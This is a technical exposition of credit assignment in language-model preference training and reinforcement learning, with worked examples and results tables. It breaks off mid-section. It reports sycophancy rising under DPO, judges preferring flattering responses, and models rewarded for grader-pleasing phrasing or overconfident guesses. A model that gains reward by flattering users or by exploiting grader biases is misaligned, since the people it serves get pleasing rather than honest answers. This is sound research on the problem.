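Language models acting as judges preferred the flattering version of a response in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. One of these flattering rewrites opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", a stock phrase that adds nothing to the answer.

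Later work has found more biases of this kind. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for the number of paragraphs, among other features. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even the best reward models are sensitive to the style of particular model families, and warns that this can reward familiar phrasing over quality. A policy could then earn extra reward just for sounding like the model its grader is based on.

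### The spread of "rather than"

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the use of "rather than" in papers on language technology rose from 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, it used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals.

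To test whether the phrase raises graders' scores, the researchers took 424 sentences that contained it and deleted the clause it introduced. Four open reward models scored both versions. Because reward models tend to give longer text higher scores, the researchers also replaced the clause with one of equal length that made no contrast.

| Reward model | Gain from the "rather than" clause | Gain from the replacement clause | Difference |
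|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

Most of the gain, but not all of it, came from having more text. A lead of 0.63 corresponds to a predicted preference of 65 percent. Each sentence had only one replacement, so the rest of the gain may come from what the clauses said rather than from the contrast itself.

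Human raters favoured the phrase "rather than" at least as much as language models did. Adjusted for length, the odds of being preferred were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high for responses containing the phrase in two datasets with human ratings, and 0.99 and 1.09 times as high in two datasets rated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Responses with the phrase may also have been better in other ways.

Instructions to be honest may add to the habit. In one dataset, the developers assigned instructions to the responding models at random. Compared with telling a model to be helpful, telling it to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15 percent and of "not X but Y" by 34 percent, and lowered the odds of "not only X but also Y" by 32 percent. The models apparently showed honesty by mentioning a stronger claim and saying they were not making it.

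Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training rewards such a move in a single response but doesn't account for the harm of repeating it. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses without knowing where they came from, and each found about one in ten of the uses from 2026 annoying. At that rate, a paper with eight uses, the average in 2026, would have a 57 percent chance of containing at least one annoying use. Both labellers knew the hypothesis, and they seldom agreed on which uses were annoying.

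### How preference pairs can pass on phrases the judge ignored

Coarse credit can systematically spread a phrase in one common kind of training. For each pair, DPO changes the weights in proportion to

$$w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The weight $w$ shrinks as the model learns to tell them apart. Every token of the preferred response gets the same $+w$, and every token of the rejected one gets $-w$. That is uniform credit again. But other models often wrote the responses, and the pushes on neutral tokens are only sure to average out when the model in training wrote them itself.

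Suppose those other models add a disclaimer after 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, as in the earlier example. The judge looks only at the answer and always prefers the right one. The model in training adds a disclaimer just 30 percent of the time. Leaving out $w$, the first update's average push on the disclaimer's log-odds is

$$0.8 - 0.3 = +0.5$$

after right answers and

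$$-(0.4 - 0.3) = -0.1$$

after wrong ones. The model learns to end right answers with a disclaimer that made no difference to the judge. Exact token-level credit would give the disclaimer nothing.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that preference training can spread a habit even when no judge favors it. OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users more than doubled during its DPO stage. About half of the pairs in that stage came from a rule that prefers the stronger model's response regardless of content. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in most of the others. Training on the rule-based pairs alone produced more agreement than training on the judged pairs alone. A judge's preferences can't explain that result, but the experiment doesn't test whether assigning credit to smaller parts of each response would have prevented it.

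A model doesn't always pick up a phrase when raters slightly prefer it and every token in a response gets the same credit. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the open model Tülu 3 write papers after three successive stages of training, which were imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Raters of Tülu 3's preference data had slightly favoured "rather than", but the last version used it no more often than the first. *Not X, but When* (2026) looked at the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y". Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of twelve open models, taken at various stages of training, used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters.

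These habits are therefore strongest in models whose training data nobody outside the companies can examine. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which covers models' overuse of self-corrections such as "good, indeed excellent", also attributes the habit to preference training, but calls the link inferential because it compared human text only with text from fully trained models. Some recent models have hardly been studied. For Grok 4.7, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) could cite only three user comments from one discussion thread.

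### Graders that reward hedges

Unlike most stock phrases, a hedge can give the reader information about the answer, so a grader's preference for hedges is harder to judge. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, reworded 96 responses to questions about images but kept the claims the same. They changed statements such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openers such as "Based on the visual information in the image".

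All three language model judges gave the new versions higher scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. The average score from Claude Opus 5, for example, rose from 2.19 to 2.35. The judges also flagged slightly fewer responses for invented details. The researchers added hedges and openers together, so the test doesn't show which the judges liked.

In a large set of response pairs judged by language models, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After Liang and colleagues trained a small model on such pairs with DPO, it hedged 2.3 times as often as before and wrote "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. The judges' preference may not explain the whole increase. Twelve other models had written the responses, so DPO's uniform credit could have passed on some of their hedges even if the judges had been indifferent to hedging.

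No study of hedges or stock phrases has separated these two causes by changing the credit while keeping the grader's choices the same. A study could do this by deleting each hedge, scoring the response again, and crediting the hedge only with the difference in score. Kou and colleagues use "ritual" for a construction that does nothing and became established through noisy credit. Readers can't tell from a finished response whether a phrase is a ritual or one that the grader preferred.

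Hedging can also protect a response from a strict grader. If a judge marks each claim about an image as right or wrong, "possibly a dog" is safer than "a dog". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, therefore multiplies the reward by 0.905 for each hedge beyond a free allowance, so five extra hedges reduce the reward to 61 percent.

A reward model can learn by accident to score hedged responses higher. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a control dataset in which the preferred responses happened to be longer and more hedged. The correlation between the reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging was 0.07 before training on this dataset and 0.26 after.

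### Graders that punish doubt

Other graders prefer confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested tended to prefer answers with high stated confidence to those with low, some much more than others. Language models trained on human feedback also overstated their confidence on five sets of questions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more expressions that weaken a claim, such as "I think it's", than expressions that strengthen it. The versions trained on human feedback did the opposite, but they had also learned from written examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grader's effect.

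If a reward model penalizes "I'm not sure" regardless of the answer, training removes the phrase both from guesses and from answers the model knows. Exact token-level credit would also remove it, because those words cause the penalty.

An automatic checker can also encourage overconfidence, because a guess with a 10 percent chance of success earns more on average than admitting ignorance. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that Tülu 3's rate of confident errors reached 3.83 percent after reinforcement learning with such a checker, 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37 percent higher than after DPO. The paper measured confident errors rather than missing hedges, but the rate rose at a stage where no grader could have preferred a confident tone.

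The evidence that graders like hedges comes from different tasks than the evidence that they dislike them. "I think it's Paris" sounds evasive as an answer to an easy question, while "appears to be" can sound careful in a description of a blurry photograph. The graders also differ. The tests on short answers used reward models from 2023 and 2024, and Liang and colleagues used language models from 2026. A developer therefore can't assume that preference training makes a model more or less cautious in general.

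### The decline of the medical disclaimer

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor.

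| Year of release | Responses with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but 0.3 percent of those about drug safety and interactions. Models released in the same year also differed widely. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2 percent of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5 percent. In 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

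Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers in answers to questions about medical images fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26.9 percent of mammograms, 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and 26.0 percent of skin images. A simple average over the four models would be about 10 percent, still a fall, but a much smaller one.

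Advice to see a professional has survived better. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. The models recommended consulting a professional in 85 percent of the answers, but said they weren't qualified in only 11 percent. Twenty-one of them said so in fewer than 2 percent of their answers. Models recommended a professional in 95 percent of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66 percent of answers to clinicians with the same case. The advice therefore isn't purely a fixed formula, although giving it in two thirds of answers to clinicians suggests that some of it is automatic.

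A disclaimer that appeared in a quarter of responses nearly disappeared, though it should have become more common if uniform credit steadily spread common phrases. Developers may have removed disclaimers from their example responses, or graders may have started to mark them down. More accurate models may also need them less. Across the image models, accuracy and disclaimers had a correlation of −0.64, but newer models tend to be more accurate and use fewer disclaimers, whether or not the two are linked. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because the companies don't publish how they train for safety. For disclaimers, too, no study separates the effect of credit from the effect of graders' preferences.

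### Calibrated hedges and fixed formulas

A calibrated hedge appears where the model is likely to be wrong, and its wording matches how likely that is, whereas a fixed formula appears regardless. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it hedges on 60 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones. A hedged answer is then right 25 percent of the time, and an unhedged answer 67 percent. If the model instead hedges on 60 percent of both, hedged and unhedged answers are each right half the time, so readers can't use the hedge to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

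People's responses to hedges depend on where the hedges appear. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted or rejected an AI partner's turns in a shared task. When the researchers hedged every incorrect turn and no others, acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 were on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on the errors the model had flagged and by 18 points on correct turns, though neither change was statistically significant. The model's own hedges seem to have made people warier in general without helping them spot mistakes.

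Whether training produces calibrated hedges depends on how the grader scores them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a language model to rate honesty on five levels. A correct and confident answer is at the top, followed by one that is correct but uncertain. An answer that is wrong but unconfident is on the fourth level, and one that is confidently wrong is at the bottom. Numbering the levels from 5 down to 1, and writing $p$ for the chance that the answer is right, the expected scores are

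$$\text{confident: } 5p + (1 - p) = 1 + 4p, \qquad \text{hedged: } 4p + 2(1 - p) = 2 + 2p$$

The hedge raises the expected score only if $p$ is below one half. A grader that applied this scale accurately would train the model to hedge on answers that are more likely wrong than right. A grader that added or subtracted the same amount for every hedge would train the model to hedge always or never.

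Even a well-placed hedge becomes tiresome if the model always words it the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) asks human raters to judge whether expressions of doubt are varied, natural, helpful and suited to the context, regardless of whether the answers are correct. The raters see three answers from each version of a model side by side, so they can notice when all three begin with the same hedge, which a grader that scores one response at a time cannot do.

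## Estimating each token's contribution from the outcome

Uniform credit adjusts a stock phrase's probability correctly on average, but noisily in any single update. One remedy is to keep the single reward for the whole response and estimate each token's contribution to it, without training a separate grader for individual steps. The estimate can come from a value function, sampled continuations, the reward model or the policy's own probabilities. A good estimate removes most of the noise, but a bad one can be worse than uniform credit because it may shift a phrase's probability in the same wrong direction every time.

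### One mistake in five steps

Suppose a ticket costs 40 dollars. A buyer gets a 25 percent discount and then pays a booking fee of 5 dollars per ticket, so three tickets cost 105 dollars. A model answers in five steps:

1. Let's work through this step by step.
2. The discount is 25 percent of 40 dollars, which is 10 dollars.
3. So each ticket costs 20 dollars after the discount.
4. With the fee, each ticket costs 25 dollars.
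5. Three tickets cost 75 dollars.

The checker gives a reward of 0. Suppose the model had a 60 percent chance of answering correctly at the start. The opening line doesn't change that chance, and working out the discount raises it to 70 percent. The wrong subtraction cuts it to 10 percent rather than zero because the model might still notice the mistake. The chance falls to 5 percent after the fourth step and to zero after the last.

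The exact advantage of each step is the change in that chance: 0, +0.1, −0.6, −0.05 and −0.05. These add up to −0.6, the reward of 0 minus the 0.6 expected at the start. Uniform credit with a perfect baseline would give −0.6 to all five steps, including the harmless opening line and the correct discount.

### How PPO blends estimates over time

PPO doesn't know the exact chances, so it uses the value function's estimates $V$. The estimated change at token $t$ is

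$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and at the last token the actual reward takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$. PPO then adds a fading share of the later changes, which researchers call generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. For simplicity, each step of the ticket problem counts as one token in the table, and the value function is assumed to be exact.

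| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening line | 0 | −0.11 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 2. Correct discount | +0.10 | −0.22 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 3. Wrong subtraction | −0.60 | −0.64 | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| 4. Adding the fee | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 5. Final answer | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.60 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each step gets only its own change. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets its own change plus all later ones, which add up to the final reward minus the estimate just before the step. Steps before the mistake therefore still get the full blame, while steps after it get very little.

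In practice, software applies $\lambda$ at every token, so credit fades quickly with distance. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token ten places before a mistake gets 60 percent as much blame for it as the mistake itself, and a token 100 places before gets 0.6 percent. A stock phrase that introduces a decisive step therefore shares that step's credit or blame. If the value function is exact, the shared credit and blame cancel on average, as they do under uniform credit.

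A real value function makes errors, and the choice of $\lambda$ determines whether they can bias the update. With $\lambda = 1$, the update uses only the value estimate for the text before the token, which acts as a baseline and can't introduce bias. With any smaller $\lambda$, the update also uses the estimate after the token, whose errors can bias it.

### A good predictor can give bad credit

The model in the earlier example is right half the time and writes a disclaimer after 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Suppose it also writes a friendly closing line whenever it leaves out the disclaimer. Neither the disclaimer nor the closing line affects the reward.

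Now suppose the value function can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its estimate before the closing words is 0.5 in every response. After a disclaimer the best estimate is 2/3, since two thirds of the responses with disclaimers are right, and after a friendly line it is 1/4. Both estimates are accurate given what the value function can detect. But with $\lambda = 0$, the disclaimer gets an advantage of +0.17 and the friendly line gets −0.25.

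The expected push on the log-odds of a disclaimer is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the two estimates, where $p$ is the probability of a disclaimer. The push is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.42 = +0.07 after right answers and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.42 = +0.10 after wrong ones. Training therefore makes disclaimers more common in both cases, even though they predict success without causing it. The push fades as disclaimers become equally common after right and wrong answers, because they then no longer predict success. With $\lambda = 1$ or uniform credit, the expected push would have been zero.

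A method that assigns credit token by token can create the habit it was meant to prevent. Giving every token the same credit is noisy but avoids this error. Zhang considers value functions and judges to be predictive proxies for causal credit unless researchers calibrate them against real continuations or interventions.

### Sampling continuations instead

In practice, value functions often predict poorly. Training gives every point in a response the same target, the final 0 or 1, so the value function has to learn from many different responses which points mattered. The 2025 VinePPO paper tested learned value functions on mathematical reasoning and found that they barely beat random guessing at ranking alternative next steps.

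VinePPO keeps PPO's update but drops the value function. At the end of each reasoning step, the model finishes the solution several times, and the average reward is used as the value at that point. In the ticket problem, six of nine continuations might reach the right answer from the end of the second step, and one of nine from the end of the third. The wrong subtraction then gets an advantage of 1/9 − 6/9 = −0.56, close to the exact −0.6.

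These estimates are unbiased because each one averages the rewards of continuations sampled from the model, but they can be noisy. If a stock phrase leaves the chance of success at 50 percent, its estimated advantage is the difference between two averages of $K$ continuations, with a variance of $2 \times 0.25 / K$. Uniform credit with a perfect baseline has a variance of 0.25, so averaging two continuations per point gives no improvement. Averaging nine reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.24. When a disclaimer follows a settled answer, every continuation earns the same reward, so the error is zero.

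Generating the continuations takes a lot of computation. If a solution has ten steps of 100 tokens, nine continuations from each of the nine points between steps come to about 40,000 tokens, 40 times the length of the solution. The total grows with the square of the length, so one response at DeepSeek-R1's average of 23,000 tokens would require about 24 million tokens of continuations. On shorter mathematics problems, VinePPO reached PPO's accuracy in as little as a third of the time because it needed far fewer updates. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) highlights another VinePPO finding, that most tokens in a solution don't change the chance of solving the problem.

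Sampling continuations also requires software that can return to an earlier point and start again. This is easy with plain text but harder when an agent has already sent an email or changed a database. Zhang proves that without such restarts, even the sign of an action's credit may be impossible to determine. Suppose an agent queries either database A or database B, depending on something missing from the log, and always succeeds. Perhaps A always works and B would have failed half the time, or perhaps the reverse is true. The logs would be identical in both cases, so no amount of logged text would be enough to determine whether querying A deserves credit or blame.

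### Showing the value function other responses

A value function needs information about what counts as a right answer and what the model is likely to write next, but the text so far may not contain either. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides both by adding other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards, to the value function's input. The policy never receives this information, so it can still answer new questions without it.

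The extra information must not depend on the token being credited, given the text before it. Other responses to the prompt meet this condition, but the rest of the same response doesn't. If the input revealed that the current response fails, the value function would estimate 0 at every token, and every advantage would be zero. When Manvi and colleagues trained a value function with this leak, its training error fell to zero, but its estimates did not correlate with those of the version without the leak.

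They used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and generated 32 responses to each mathematics problem. To check the value function, they estimated the true value at nine points in each of 16 responses by sampling eight continuations from each point. These are the squared errors:

| Part of the response | Ordinary value function | With other responses in its input |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
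| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ordinary value function did very badly in the middle. For comparison, always guessing 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25. Giving the value function the correct answer to the problem helped less than giving it other responses, presumably because the answer contains no information about how the model tends to go wrong. Each time the number of responses doubled, the prediction loss fell by about a tenth.

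Manvi and colleagues then trained the policy on 1,024 responses and varied how far PPO relied on the value function. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 |
| PPO, ordinary value function, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 |
| PPO, ordinary value function, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 |
| PPO, improved value function, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 |
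| PPO, improved value function, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 |

The improved value function made little difference when PPO used it mainly as a baseline, but the gains were large when PPO relied on it completely. Relying completely on the ordinary value function left accuracy on MATH-500 slightly below where it started. The disclaimer example has the same trade-off, since a low $\lambda$ removes noise but lets the value function's errors into the update.

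The comparison somewhat favors the method, because its value function had already learned from a large collection of responses, 32 to a problem, that GRPO didn't use. Reading 32 responses at once also takes a great deal of memory, since at the maximum length of 32,000 tokens each they come to about a million tokens. The researchers tested only one small model on mathematics, with a value function that they trained once and then kept fixed.

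In one response, the estimated value rose when the model retracted a wrong answer and wrote the right one. In another, it dropped when the model wrote, well before the final answer, that an expression equals 1/2 when it equals 0. A value function this precise should give a stock phrase almost no credit, particularly if the phrase also appears in the failed responses it receives as input. If the phrase appears only in the successful ones, the value function could estimate a higher value when it appears. The experiments measured accuracy, not wording, so they don't show which happens more often.

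### Dividing up a reward model's score

When a reward model does the grading, its own computations can show which parts of a response affected the score. The simplest method scores the response after every token and gives each token the change:

$$c_t = r(a_1, \dots, a_t) - r(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

RED gives each token the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the response. These changes add up to the final score minus the score of an empty response. If an answer scores 1.2 just before its disclaimer and 1.5 just after it, the disclaimer's tokens get 0.3 in total. The method needs very little extra computation, because a typical reward model can produce all the partial scores in one forward pass.

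But the method assumes that scores of unfinished text are meaningful, and reward models are trained on finished responses. A partial score rates the text as if it ended there, whereas a value function predicts the score of the finished response. "The maximum dose is" would score badly as a complete answer, so the number that completes it may get too much credit. A plan gets credit only if the reward model gives plans high scores, not for the good answer it leads to. Similarly, if the reward model gives higher scores to text with stock phrases such as disclaimers, the method credits the tokens in those phrases directly.

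Another way to divide the score is to use attention weights. A language model processes each token using information from earlier tokens, and its attention weights set how much each one contributes. If the reward model produces its score at the last token, software can divide the score among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights at that position. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the weights.

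Dividing the reward by attention assumes that the tokens with the most attention contributed the most, which often isn't true. Khandoga and colleagues point to a long debate over this assumption and conclude that finding out which tokens matter requires changing the text, because attention only shows which tokens the model attends to. Attention weights are also never negative, so if a response scores 2 and a disclaimer has a tenth of the attention, the disclaimer gets +0.2 even if the score would have been higher without it.

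### Using the reward model's gradients

Gradients can show whether a token raised or lowered the score. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* introduces a method, DATC, that calculates how the reward model's score would change with a small change to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. From this, it predicts the effect of putting any other token in that place. Let $q_b$ be the policy's probability for candidate $b$, and let $L_b$ be the predicted score with that candidate minus the average over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If the model actually wrote token $a$ at position $t$, the credit is

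$$d_t = \frac{q_a L_a - \sum_b q_b^2 L_b}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale GRPO uses to normalise rewards. This estimates how quickly the score would rise if the update made the written token likelier. If there are only two candidates and the written one, with probability $p$, has a predicted lead of $g$, the formula reduces to $2p(1-p)^2 g/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, that is $0.25g$ when the candidates are equally likely, and $0.0002g$ when the written token had a probability of 99 percent. Within a stock phrase, DATC therefore finds almost nothing to credit after the opening words.

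DATC doesn't use $d_t$ as the advantage. It uses it to divide GRPO's advantage $A$ among the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\text{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{A\,d_t}{\tau}\right)$$

The softmax turns the values into positive shares that add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the shares are. The weights average 1, and in the main experiments each lies between 0.25 and 4. Tokens that the reward model's gradient favours get more credit in a good response and less blame in a bad one.

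The paper compares DATC with GRPO, RED and P2T, an older gradient method that estimates the effect of replacing a token but ignores how likely the policy was to write each alternative. All four methods started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. For the last column, seven people chose the best of the four responses to each of 120 prompts.

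| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Prompts won with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 | 16.7% |
| RED | 13.2 | 22.3 | 3.3% |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 | 15.0% |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 | 65.0% |

DATC's developers ran all four methods, so the older ones may not have performed at their best. Still, RED's result shows that detailed credit can be much worse than none. Shuffling DATC's weights among the tokens of each response lowered the AlpacaEval score to 32.6, below GRPO's, so the gain depended on which tokens got which weights. The gain was much smaller for the version of the model already trained to follow instructions, whose score rose only from 72.8 to 73.7.

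DATC adds 6 to 9 percent to the computing time. It needs a reward model whose internal gradients are available and whose vocabulary matches the policy's, so it can't work with an answer checker or with a judge that returns only a score.

DATC is likely to make the problem of grader-favoured phrases worse. If the reward model's gradient favours the first word of a hedge, that word can get four times the normal credit in a good response and as little as a quarter of the normal blame in a bad one. This is hard to judge even in one of the paper's own examples, where a response says "The Greek Empire, or more accurately, Ancient Greece" and DATC gives "accurately" a very high weight. The paper presents this as credit for more precise terminology. The correction is real, but "or more accurately" is also a self-correcting formula that chatbots overuse, and the weight doesn't show whether the correction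 or the formula raised the reward.

### Masking parts of a solution

With a checkable answer there is no reward model to examine, but the policy can serve as a measuring instrument. Khandoga and colleagues hide one part of a solution at a time behind placeholder tokens and measure how much less likely the policy finds its final answer. If $x$ is the problem, $r$ the reasoning, $a$ the answer and $r_{-k}$ the reasoning with part $k$ hidden, the importance of that part is

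$$I_k = \log P_\theta(a \mid x, r) - \log P_\theta(a \mid x, r_{-k})$$

Within each response, the least important part gets a weight of 0.5 and the most important a weight of 4, with the rest in between. These weights multiply the usual advantage. Computing them requires one extra reading of the solution for each hidden part, usually five to seven per response, which lengthened training by 32 to 74 percent.

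On school arithmetic, the method beat DAPO, the GRPO variant it builds on, by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points on three models of up to 3 billion parameters. Each result covers three runs, and only one of the three final gains was statistically significant. Reversing the weights, so that unimportant parts got the most credit, gave lower accuracy than DAPO on all three models, which suggests the scores contain some useful information. The method did not improve results on programming tasks.

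In one worked example, the method scores a stock opening phrase as more important than the final calculation. The problem asks how many of 36 buffet dishes a man who avoids mangoes can eat. The calculation of how many dishes contain fresh mango gets the highest importance score, 806 on the paper's scale. The opener, "Break down the problem step by step", scores 387, the third highest of nine parts, and the final calculation, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, scores lowest at 102. If the weights are based on these nine scores, the opener gets a weight of about 1.9, nearly twice what uniform credit would give it, and the final calculation gets 0.5.

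Khandoga and colleagues attribute the low score to the subtraction being mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. A simpler explanation is that the policy can copy the answer from the next line, where the 28 dishes he can eat are still visible. Hiding text while leaving later text in place has the same weakness as deleting a phrase from a finished response. It also puts placeholders where the model has never seen them, which may be why hiding an empty opener has such a large effect.

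The method also finds distractors, parts of a solution whose removal makes the final answer more likely. They make up 3.5 percent of all parts, and many are headers such as "Step 1: Calculate the total miles". Distractors were more common in right solutions, at about 4.9 percent of parts, than in wrong ones, at about 3.2 percent. The researchers nevertheless link wordiness to failure and report that 76 percent of distractors occur in wrong solutions, but 83 percent of all the parts they examined came from wrong solutions. A distractor in a wrong solution may also have been steering the model away from its mistake, since it made the wrong answer less likely.

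This kind of reweighting would not be neutral even if the scores were accurate because, like GRPO's division by length, it can give a phrase a different weight from its alternatives. If a method halves the weight on the closing disclaimer but leaves a weight of 1 on stopping, the expected push on the disclaimer is −0.04 after right answers and +0.06 after wrong ones. A method avoids this only if it gives the same weight to every token the model could have written at that point.

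### Token rewards from probability ratios

Preference training itself implies a reward for every token. In the earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, the probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{constant} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} + \text{constant}$$

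where the constant is the same for all responses to a prompt. Each term of the sum can serve as one token's reward. A method called Reinforced Token Optimization takes a model trained with DPO as $\pi^*$ and its starting model as $\pi_0$, then uses these rewards in further training. The extra cost is one reading of the response by each of the two models.

If the trained model were the best policy, each term would equal the token's exact advantage, with the drift penalty included in the expected reward, so a neutral phrase would get zero. But the preference pairs only show which whole response was better, so they don't determine how a real model divides the total among tokens. Suppose DPO raised the probability of starting a disclaimer from 10 to 30 percent only because other models' preferred responses often contained one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the disclaimer's first token gets a reward of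 $0.1 \times \log 3 \approx 0.11$. The next round of training would then reinforce the disclaimer because the last round did, even if disclaimers never affected a judge's choice.

A related method uses one model to score the same response twice, once normally and once with information about the outcome in the prompt, and takes the change in each token's log-probability as a signal of credit. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested this on 400 solutions to mathematics problems. They told the model that a solution was right and "absolutely wonderful", then told it that the same solution was wrong and "absolutely terrible". If the signal measured credit, the two messages should have shifted each token's log-probability in opposite directions, but among the tokens with a noticeable shift both times, 91 to 96 percent shifted in the same direction.

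The largest changes were mostly in words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while numbers and mathematical signs hardly changed. When He and colleagues used the largest changes to decide whether a token got credit or blame, they reversed GRPO's sign for only 1.5 to 5 percent of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates. The reward fell to zero and the models repeated words like "the" and "but" until they reached the length limit. The faulty credit signal caused this repetition, even though the checker graded only the answer.

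He and colleagues then used the size of the change but not its direction. Their method takes up to 20 percent of the credit from the most sensitive tokens and spreads it over the whole response. On five mathematics competitions, it beat GRPO by an average of 4.7 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model. It requires two extra readings of each response.

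The gain is weak evidence that connecting words had been getting too much credit, because giving the same tokens up to 20 percent more credit also improved on GRPO, though by less. Removing up to half of their credit, or all of it, made training collapse. Words like "Therefore" may contribute little to the answer, but the model apparently needs some training on them to write coherent text.

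## Scoring steps and tokens directly

The methods so far start with one reward for a whole response and estimate which tokens contributed to it. Developers can also collect more feedback by having a grader score each step or a stronger model score each token. This gives finer-grained credit, but the credit then also depends on the grader's preferences. For instance, a grader that looks for errors may give a stock phrase full marks because it contains none.

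### Sound steps and promising steps

A process reward scores a step on whether it is sound, while a value function predicts whether the attempt will succeed. The two often agree because mistakes tend to lead to wrong answers.

Process rewards, value functions and final-answer checkers disagree when a wrong step still leads to the right answer. In the ticket problem, three tickets at 40 dollars with a 25 percent discount and a 5-dollar fee each cost 105 dollars. Suppose the model writes that the discount is 12 dollars, but then writes that each ticket costs 30 dollars after the discount and 35 with the fee, for a total of 105. The discount is 10 dollars, so a process reward penalises the false line whatever follows. If the model recovers from such a slip four times in ten, an exact value function gives 0.4 after that line and close to 1 once the model has written the correct 30-dollar price.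 A final-answer checker gives the response full marks.

A step can also be correct without helping. "Let's work through this step by step" doesn't change the chance of success, so its exact advantage is zero, but a step grader has no error to penalize. The labelling rules for *VersaPRM* (2025), a step grader for several subjects, use three labels, including "good" for a correct step that makes reasonable progress and "OK" for one that is correct but redundant, such as "Good job!" The reward for such a redundant step in training then depends on the number developers assign to "OK".

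### Human labels for steps

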